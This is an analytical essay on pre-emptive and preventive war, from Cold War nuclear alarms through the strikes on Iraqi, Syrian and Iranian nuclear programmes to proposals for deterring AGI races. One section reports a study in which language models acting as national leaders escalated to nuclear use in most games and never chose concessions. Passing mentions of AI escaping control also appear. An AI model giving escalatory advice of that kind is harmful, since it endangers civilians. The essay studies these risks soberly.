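Schelling finds that two equally trustworthy rivals could both be safer without warning systems, as long as each still preferred peace to a successful surprise attack. But they would struggle to enforce an agreement to react less hastily to alarms, because inspectors cannot see how long an officer will wait to be sure an attack is real. He suggests that each side could instead visibly limit its own ability to attack by surprise, or that the richer one could pay to improve the other's warning system.

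### How often states have struck first out of fear

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) describes the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that war becomes more likely when technology and other conditions make attacking easier and more effective. If this often happened because states feared being struck first, we should find many pre-emptive wars in history.

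The political scientist Dan Reiter looked for pre-emptive wars in "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth" (1995). He counted a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, he found only three: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. China's case is debatable, because Mao feared American troops on his border but also wanted to save a communist ally.

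Reiter's main explanation is that a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose its friends. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused to let the air force strike first, because she expected to need American help.

Another reason is that the losses from war usually outweigh the gains from striking first. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that pre-emption becomes attractive only when the advantage of going first is so large that no peaceful bargain would satisfy both sides. Suppose two evenly matched states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 20 by going to war. Fighting is then worth 30 to each, so both would prefer any division that gave each more than 30. If going first raises a state's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, each must get more than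 40. If it raises the chance by 20 points, each must get more than 50, which no division can provide. Even a smaller advantage leaves less room for a deal, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, found a much higher figure. He examined 79 wars from 1816 to 1997 and estimated that 29 per cent were pre-emptive or preventive (19 to 33 per cent, depending on the coding). He included almost any war in which a state that accepted the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His databases do not record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so he could not separate the two types.

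Lindley's count is therefore compatible with Reiter's, since nearly all of the roughly 23 wars Lindley counted could have been preventive. His count may also be too high, because a satisfied state might attack to protect an ally. But Lindley found that the satisfied states that attacked had less than half the power of their opponents, while states trying to overturn the existing order usually attacked much weaker ones. He takes this as a sign of desperation. If he is right, weakness will not always deter a state that is falling behind.

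None of Reiter's three wars began with a nuclear strike. The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 is only weak evidence that the risk has been small. Schelling compares a state that gets through a dangerous crisis to someone who survives a round of Russian roulette and has no reason to think the next round is safer. If each of ten crises carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one in all ten would still be about 60 per cent.

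### July 1914

The First World War is the best-known of Reiter's cases and the most disputed. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and Russia, which supported Serbia, ordered general mobilisation two days later. Germany's plan for a war against both Russia and France was to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia's slower army was ready. Each day of Russian mobilisation left Germany less time to do this. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège almost immediately. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August.

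On one reading, these timetables pushed frightened governments into a war that none of them wanted. The German historian Fritz Fischer rejected this in the 1960s, arguing that Germany's leaders had accepted or even sought war in order to expand. Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German army, had told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". His generals had a preventive motive, because they feared that Russia would be too strong for them once it completed its army reforms, due in 1917.

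Marc Trachtenberg, an American historian, argued around 1990 that the political leaders in 1914 understood what mobilisation meant and did not lose control to their generals. The German chancellor wanted Russia to mobilise first so that it would take the blame, which suggests he was not afraid of losing a race to mobilise. Leaders could still reverse course. On the evening of 29 July the Tsar cancelled an order for general mobilisation after a telegram from the Kaiser, though his ministers persuaded him to restore it the next day.

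Fear of losing days probably helps explain why diplomacy had so little time at the end of July. It does much less to explain why Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, or why Germany had encouraged it to do so. If the First World War is excluded, Reiter's count falls to two pre-emptive wars in more than a century and a half.

### Operation RYaN and the Pershing II

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence would work together to detect a surprise attack in advance. The operation was called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet intelligence officers in Western capitals had to look for signs such as lights on late in defence ministries, unusual blood-donation drives and the movements of senior officials.

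Much of what the West knows about RYaN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation. Many of the signs were also poor evidence. For example, the lights in a ministry may be on late because staff are planning a war or because cleaners are at work. A sign that is equally likely whether or not an attack is being planned should not change an analyst's estimate, however many officers report it.

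The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength, reportedly with some 40,000 weighted data points. The model scored the United States at 100, and a Soviet score of 60 counted as safe. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45. The exact number made the leaders' fear look scientific, although it depended on weights chosen by the KGB's own experts.

Some of the fear had a more solid basis. In December 1979 NATO decided to put 108 Pershing II missiles in West Germany, along with cruise missiles in several countries, in response to new Soviet missiles aimed at Europe. A Pershing II could hit its target within about ten minutes of launch, compared with half an hour for a missile from the United States. It was accurate to about 30 metres. The Americans gave its range as about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but Soviet planners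 suspected it could fly further.

The first Pershing IIs arrived in November 1983. The full force of 108 missiles carried one warhead each, too few to destroy the Soviet Union's roughly 1,400 silos, but a few of them might have killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand", addressed this danger from 1985.

### Able Archer 83

US-Soviet relations were very bad in 1983. In March Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, and on 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. On 26 September the Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, so he reported the alarm as false. Sunlight reflected off high clouds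 seems to have caused it.

From 7 to 11 November, NATO staff held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise to practise the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. That year they used a new message format and observed periods of radio silence. During the exercise, KGB headquarters wrongly told its stations that American bases had gone on alert. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness. According to American documents released in 2021, their orders included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

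Leonard Perroots, the general in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert level. A higher alert level would have been one of the signs of attack that Soviet observers were looking for. The exercise ended, and the Soviet aircraft stood down.

American intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, prompted partly by a complaint from Perroots, disagreed. In a report kept secret until 2015, it criticised the earlier assessments as too confident and said that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

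The historian Simon Miles argues the opposite in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020), drawing heavily on the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies. He says that RYaN was still being set up in 1983, and that Warsaw Pact intelligence services knew that Able Archer was an exercise. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior member of the Soviet General Staff at the time, later said he did not remember the exercise.

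Neither side has all the evidence. The advisory board had secret American reports on Soviet forces but knew little of what the Politburo discussed. Miles had records from the Soviet Union's allies, but many Soviet military records are still closed, and the documents about nuclear preparations came out after his article. The alert fits either view, since a commander might arm a few aircraft because he expects an attack, or as a precaution even though he doesn't expect one. Nobody has produced evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first.

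Soviet leaders had little to gain from striking first in 1983, because American submarines would have survived. If peace is worth 0, striking first −90 and a simultaneous exchange −95, a government has to be about 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking makes sense. Soviet leaders could therefore be very frightened and still have good reason to wait. A technology that made a disarming strike feasible would remove much of that reason.

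### What AI could do to warning

The Pershing II reduced warning time, and Soviet leaders worried that they would have too little time to decide. AI could add to this pressure by helping an attacker prepare faster or disrupt communications. It could also relieve some of the pressure, since software that checks sensor data in seconds leaves people more of the half hour to think. But a government that expects to lose its silos or leaders quickly may adopt launch on warning or delegate the decision instead of using that time. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted the United States to have forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". Such forces must be able to survive a first strike, and AI might put their survival in doubt.

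How much leaders should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. On a quiet day, when leaders put the chance of attack at one in 100,000, an alarm has only a 9 per cent chance of being real. In a crisis, when they put it at one in 1,000, the chance that the alarm is real rises to 91 per cent. With the first set of scores in Schelling's model, they should ignore the alarm on the quiet day and act on it in the crisis.

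If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, leaders would clearly benefit, and an alarm in a crisis would almost certainly be real. But an alarm on a quiet day would now have about a 50 per cent chance of being real, just above the 46 per cent threshold. Leaders who would have ignored every quiet-day alarm from the old system might launch over a rare false one from the new system. Schelling similarly cautioned that better warning technology does not always make both sides safer.

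Engineers would also have trouble knowing how reliable such a system was. Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train the AI on simulated ones, and they might leave out causes of false alarms such as sunlight reflecting off clouds. In November 1979 computers at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed in a training scenario. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes. If an AI merged all the sensor data into a single assessment, officers might lose that independent check.

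A third party might also fake a warning. Schelling mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns, an Australian political scientist, on "catalytic war", in which an outsider provokes two rivals into fighting through an act that each might blame on the other. AI makes it easier to forge a general's voice or a video of a president. Such a forgery would not trigger a satellite warning, but if it convinced leaders that they were in a crisis, they would be far more likely to believe the next false alarm from their sensors.

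AI might also provide better evidence that no attack is coming. With frequent satellite images and software to search them, Soviet analysts in November 1983 could have seen that American bases were not on alert. Schelling thought such reassurance was worth providing deliberately, because a state that is not planning an attack benefits when its rival can see this. But satellites good enough to show that missile trucks are still in their garrisons also show an attacker where to aim.

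Governments could share warnings without sharing pictures of their forces. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow to exchange data on missile launches, but it never opened. The plan resembled Schelling's idea of improving the other side's warning system.

### AI models in simulated crises

AI could also influence a crisis by advising leaders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, behaved as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive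 one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Nuclear threats and attacks did little to deter opponents, who de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Payne records three moves to this level, all in games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Gemini chose it deliberately by the fourth turn of a scenario built around fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, once in that scenario. In the main text, Payne attributes both cases to accidents that escalated choices already near the top of the scale, but some of his footnotes describe them as the model's own decisions.

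The same fear did not always lead to the same behaviour. In one game of the first-strike scenario, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and chose to de-escalate. In another, GPT-5.2 sent a nuclear signal, expecting it to show resolve without provoking an immediate response, but Claude escalated at once.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no time limit, but it escalated sharply and won 75 per cent of the games that had one. A government that tested an AI adviser only in exercises without deadlines might therefore be misled about what the adviser would recommend in the last minutes of a crisis.

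These results are weak evidence about real decisions to strike first. There were only a few games per scenario, and the deadlines came with different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. Some prompts included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again, which invites aggression. A model could also win a game by nuclear escalation, and it had no cities to lose. No humans played the same scenarios for comparison, although Payne cites an earlier experiment in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

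### The promise of human control

Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at a meeting in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, call China's public agreement a valuable first step. They say AI in nuclear operations is not currently a priority for the Pentagon, though work continues on uses such as protecting the command network from hackers.

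A government could keep to the 2024 statement while relying on AI for almost everything that happens before the decision. Petrov and Perroots were judging what the other side was doing, not deciding whether to launch. The statement does not require a human to make that judgment.

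## Preventive attack: the logic and the nuclear record

A government that does not expect to be attacked may still have a reason to start a war, because it fears the demands a rival could make after growing stronger. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thinks such preventive motives have been more common and more important than pre-emptive ones. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who believed that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Taylor probably overstated this, because preventive motives rarely cause a war on their own. Nuclear weapons programmes offer a clearer test, because several governments have had to decide whether to stop a rival's by force.

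### The commitment problem

Because war is destructive, two states can usually find a deal both prefer to fighting. But a rising state can't credibly promise to make no new demands when it is stronger, because no court or police force would hold it to the promise and it would gain by breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In 1914, for example, Russia might have promised Austria-Hungary and Germany not to press its growing advantage in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

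A simple version has two periods. Two states dispute a prize, such as influence over a region, which is worth 1 in each period, and they care equally about both. The declining state would win a war with probability p now and q later, and fighting would cost it c. The winner of a war in the first period keeps the prize for both, so attacking now is worth 2p − c on average. If the declining state waits, the most the rising state can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period it gets only what it could win by fighting, which is q − c, or nothing if fighting is not worthwhile. It therefore attacks if

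2p − c > 1 + the larger of (q − c) and 0.

| Odds now (p) | Odds later (q) | Cost of war (c) | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | Attack |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Wait |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Wait |

If war would also lower the rising state's payoff by 0.1, both sides would prefer a peaceful deal to war even in the first row. The rising state would expect only 0.5 from war, so both would do better by dividing the total of 2 into 1.4 for the declining state and 0.6 for the rising one. The rising state would have to give up the whole prize in the first period and 0.4 of it in the second. But by the second period the declining state could gain nothing by fighting, so the rising state would have no reason to hand over the 0.4.

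The declining state cannot make a credible commitment either. Fearon points out that if it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall and it would not need to attack now. But few rivals would believe its threat to start a war it would probably lose.

The third row concerns retaliation, which can make a preventive attack too destructive to be worthwhile. In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize. If both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a fall of about 11 percentage points is enough. If war destroys a third, the fall must exceed 50 points. If it destroys half or more, no fall is large enough. In this model, a preventive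 attack on a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons would therefore make sense only if the attacker expected to disarm its rival or keep the fighting limited.

These models assume that both states know exactly how strong each will become, but a real government has to guess. Suppose that in the first row the rival's weapons programme has a chance r of succeeding and lowering q to 0.1, and that otherwise q stays at 0.7. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.6(1 − r), so the government should attack only if it thinks the programme is more than 50 per cent likely to succeed.

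Better information improves this guess but does not remove the commitment problem. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which became readier to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. He adds that a state may have a separate reason to attack, because deterring a rival costs money every year. If a state spends 3 a year on deterrence indefinitely and gives each year 5 per cent less weight than the one before, the total cost is 60, so a war that cost 50 and permanently removed the threat would look cheaper.

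### The Soviet Union and China

In January 1946 General Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. The government instead proposed an agreement, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, so each side was asking the other to rely on a promise.

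The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, partly because American officials expected the bomb later and knew little about where the main Soviet plants were. Other reasons included the threat to Western Europe. In April 1950 NSC-68, a policy paper for President Truman, rejected preventive war, partly because an attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. Those who feared that the bomb would make the Soviet Union bolder had some grounds, since Stalin had just approved North Korea's plan to invade the South, and some historians think the bomb was one of his reasons.

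President Kennedy was similarly alarmed about China. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. In 1964 State Department planners concluded that a Chinese bomb would change too little to justify the risks of an attack, which would delay the programme by a few years at best. That September President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one on 16 October.

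The planners were largely right about how China would behave, since it did not use its few bombs to force the United States out of Asia. In the model's terms, they expected q to stay close to p. The intelligence agencies were less accurate about the programme itself. In August they had thought a test unlikely before the end of the year. They had also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium. Bombing the suspected plutonium site might therefore have missed the material for the first bomb.

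Five years later, during border clashes with China, Soviet officials asked Americans how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites. By then China had a hydrogen bomb but few ways to deliver it. The Soviet Union did not attack.

### Osirak

Menachem Begin's government in Israel believed that the French-built Osirak reactor would let Iraq make nuclear bombs within a few years. It also thought it had to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterward could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor.

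Begin was right that Saddam Hussein was interested in a bomb, but Iraq would have had trouble making plutonium at the reactor unnoticed, because French technicians worked there and international inspectors visited. After the attack, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. By one often-quoted estimate, the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Western governments learned how large it was only after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors found and dismantled it.

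Defenders of the raid say that without it Iraq might have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, replied in "The Osirak Fallacy" (2006) that there was no evidence the attack had delayed the programme, and that the attack might have sped it up. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* cites his article alongside one by Dan Reiter, whose title questions the raid's success by putting that word in inverted commas.

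Both sides are guessing what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. The growth of the secret programme is good evidence that the attack did not end Iraq's effort, but weaker evidence that the attack caused the growth, because Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran and had its own reasons to want a bomb. Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 does not prove that the raid worked either, since enrichment was difficult and Iraq might not have built a bomb any faster with the reactor.

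### Iraq in 2003 and Syria in 2007

In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. International inspectors returned to Iraq in November and reported the following March that they had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and never restarted it.

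Saddam had helped to create the mistake by trying to keep Iran unsure whether he had chemical or biological weapons, which made his denials less convincing in Washington. Fearon explains that states often have reasons like this to hide or exaggerate their strength, so rivals discount what they say about themselves.

*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, discusses a theory of such wars by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm rather than from economic growth. If everyone could see that decision, the threat of attack would usually deter it. When a state can arm in secret, its rivals have to act on suspicion and may attack a state that is not arming. For instance, a government that attacked whenever it was 60 per cent sure of a secret programme would be wrong four times in ten,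 even with perfectly calibrated estimates. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sees a similar danger of mistaken preventive attacks over AGI.

In 2007 Israel found a building in the desert of eastern Syria that it believed was a reactor for making plutonium, built with North Korean help. American intelligence agreed about the reactor but had found no plant for extracting plutonium or other sign of a weapons programme. President Bush, who had already fought one war over mistaken intelligence, refused to bomb it and proposed diplomacy. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September.

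The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded in 2011 that the building Israel had destroyed in Syria was very likely a reactor. Syria cleared the site and is not known to have built another. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, and its silence let the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, hold back from retaliating without losing face. This is the clearest success among the cases, but Syria had depended on a foreign supplier and a single building, and civil war broke out there less than four years after the attack.

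### Iran since June 2025

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* describes as a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. The IAEA thought this was enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Israel said that Iran was close to a bomb and had secretly kept key parts of its warhead work. American intelligence and the IAEA believed Iran had stopped developing a warhead in 2003. The attackers were right about the uranium, but nobody has shown publicly that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

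Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the attack, American agencies thought Iran would need about three to six months to build a bomb, and afterwards about nine months to a year, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. These figures measure how long Iran would need if it tried. If it was not trying, the attack increased that time without delaying any actual effort to build a bomb.

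In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, citing its nuclear programme among their reasons. By May the American estimate had not changed. The United States had concentrated on conventional targets, and Eric Brewer, a former intelligence analyst, said that the uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. American officials considered sending troops to seize it. Destroying most of it might not be enough, since a tenth of the stockpile could supply one bomb.

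The estimate may understate the damage. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others have argued that American strikes on Iran's air defences made it harder for Iran to defend its nuclear sites if it rushes to build a weapon, the Straits Times reports. David Albright, a former inspector, said that Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made an Iranian bomb less certain to work. But in August experts were still warning that Iran might have enough uranium for up to ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

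The attacks have also failed to produce an agreement. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that American analysts thought further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position. In November, Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judged that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme had not succeeded so far.

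### Delay and the loss of inspections

IAEA inspectors worked in Iran almost every day before June 2025, but Iran has since kept them out of the bombed sites. On 13 November 2026 the agency told its members that it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of about 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency also does not know exactly where in Isfahan Iran has put a new enrichment plant, or whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium, according to Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán* (2026).

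Slower detection could cancel out the delay. Using the midpoint of each American estimate, the June attack raised the time Iran needs for a bomb from four and a half months to ten and a half. With daily inspections, outsiders would probably have noticed an attempt to build one within a couple of weeks, leaving about four months to respond. If they now noticed only after eight months, they would have two and a half. Israeli and American spies may do better, since they clearly had good sources in Iran, but if they took more than about six and a half months to notice, the attackers would have less time to respond than before the attack.

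Diplomacy has not brought the inspectors back. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Iran blames the attacks, and its ambassador said it would not accept being bombed while others demanded detailed information about its sites, according to *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* from Mehr News Agency, an Iranian state outlet.

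A government that expects more air strikes has reason to build underground and to hide its sites from inspectors, whose reports could help an attacker choose targets. Iran also has its own interest in making this argument, because secrecy protects it from questions about its uranium. Its nuclear chief said on 29 November that Iran had built its underground facilities because of American and Israeli threats (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Iran began its deepest enrichment plant, at Fordow, long before the 2025 strikes, so fear of an attack can lead a government to move its programme underground before any attack occurs.

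Strikes often both delay a nuclear programme and harden it. The attacker gains time if it destroys something slow to replace, such as a reactor. It gains less time if the target already has enough material for a bomb and scientists who know what to do next. The Iran attacks also show that an attacker may have to strike repeatedly, since the second war began only eight months after the first.

### When states attack and when they hold back

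Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Such attacks are rare compared with the around thirty states that have explored building a bomb. Many took place during wars already under way. In 1943, for example, Norwegian saboteurs working for the Allies damaged a plant that supplied Germany's reactor research, and in the 1980s Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station. Wartime attackers had already accepted most of the harm and risk of fighting, so their decisions are weaker evidence of why a state would start a war.

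Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps assembled a dataset of every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they found that attacks were more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, and if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. They found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. States accepted serious consequences when they believed that the rival might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive.

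Other researchers reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same result for earlier violent conflict. This confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases. Historians can also miss plans that a government considered in secret and dropped.

The finding on retaliation seems to contradict the model, in which a state does not attack if war would be too damaging. But the dataset covers only targets without nuclear weapons of their own, so it provides little evidence about attacks on a nuclear power. Leaders may also give retaliation less weight when deciding whether to consider an attack than when deciding whether to launch one.

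In 1994 the Clinton administration planned a strike on North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon, whose location it knew precisely. American commanders estimated that a resulting war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months, and much of Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery. The administration negotiated a freeze instead. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

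| Programme | Targets | Main retaliation feared | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, late 1940s | Mostly unlocated | Invasion of Western Europe | No attack |
| China, 1964 | Several sites, some misjudged | Wider war in Asia | No attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor | Limited, as Iraq was fighting Iran | Air strike |
| North Korea, 1994 | One main complex | Attack on South Korea | No attack |
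| Iraq, 2003 | No active programme | Chemical attack on troops | Invasion |
| Syria, 2007 | One reactor | Missiles fired at Israel | Air strike |
| Iran, 2025 | Three main sites, partly underground | Missiles fired at Israel and US bases | Air strikes |

Seven cases are too few to weigh these conditions against one another, but the pattern broadly fits the model. A known target was neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack, since Iraq was attacked in 2003 without one and North Korea was not attacked despite having one. The attackers expected retaliation they could bear, while the states that held back feared a much larger war, which in two cases would have fallen mainly on their allies.

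The size of the expected shift in power also mattered. A few Chinese bombs would barely have changed the balance with the United States in 1964, but one Iraqi bomb could have destroyed much of Tel Aviv. This helps explain why Israel, a small country that had fought wars with its neighbours, carried out the strikes of 1981 and 2007 and struck first in 2025.

A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon compares this to the old European practice of compensation, in which a power that gained territory allowed its rivals to gain some too. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad, dismantled about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accepted more inspections. These steps dealt with the commitment problem better than a promise would have, because Iran would have needed time to rebuild what it had given up, and inspectors would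 have noticed.

But a state that disarms then has to trust the other side. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 although inspectors said Iran was complying, and Iran later began enriching uranium far beyond the agreement's limits. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea has cited Libya's fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

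## Proposals for keeping a rival from an AI advantage

Governments deciding whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme can study several earlier cases. For AI they have mostly proposals, nearly all written since 2025. Some analysts want states to threaten sabotage against a rival that gets too far ahead. Others want states to protect their own AI industry, reassure the rival, agree on limits or try to win the race.

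### When AI would tempt a state to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine how further progress towards AGI would affect international stability, leaving aside whether AGI is technically feasible. They think four considerations determine how tempting a preventive attack would be.

| What leaders consider | What makes an attack more tempting |
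|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | It will be large, fast and lasting |
| How well an attack would work | The rival's AI depends on a few exposed data centres |
| What an attack would cost | Leaders think they can avoid a general war |
| Whether conflict is coming anyway | They expect the rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger |

Slow adoption of AI by companies and armed forces would lower the risk of war, because leaders would think they had time to catch up. Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely overall, and find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. That makes sense, because a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons, while a state that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast. Yet most proposals for avoiding war focus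 on the state that is behind, usually China.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the danger depends heavily on what leaders believe. Jack Clark (2025) points out in *Import AI 430* that experts who convince leaders of AI's power may therefore also make an attack more likely. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he has a stake in how leaders see the technology. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but they may also underestimate the risk of losing control of it.

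### MAIM, premise by premise

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect the prospect of sabotage to deter any state from trying to gain sole control of the most powerful AI. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

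For MAIM to work, leaders must see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their country's survival. They might see it that way because the first state to get superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, as Wildeford summarises the argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Delaney notes that China would have to expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence.

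China may not expect this. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might let American companies do the pioneering work, then copy it and try to use it better. Sabotage would then hurt China too. Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that an AI that escaped its makers' control would endanger every country, whoever built it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that leaders might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962. They would be most likely to do so if the rival's AI were clearly and rapidly improving itself, so leaders who are complacent today could change their minds quickly.

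Rivals would also have to notice the bid in time. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that they would have poor intelligence and no clear threshold for acting. AI takes over research gradually, with no definite moment comparable to a missile launch. A government that decided to act once AI did half of a rival's AI research would need to know that share fairly accurately, and even the rival's own managers might disagree about it.

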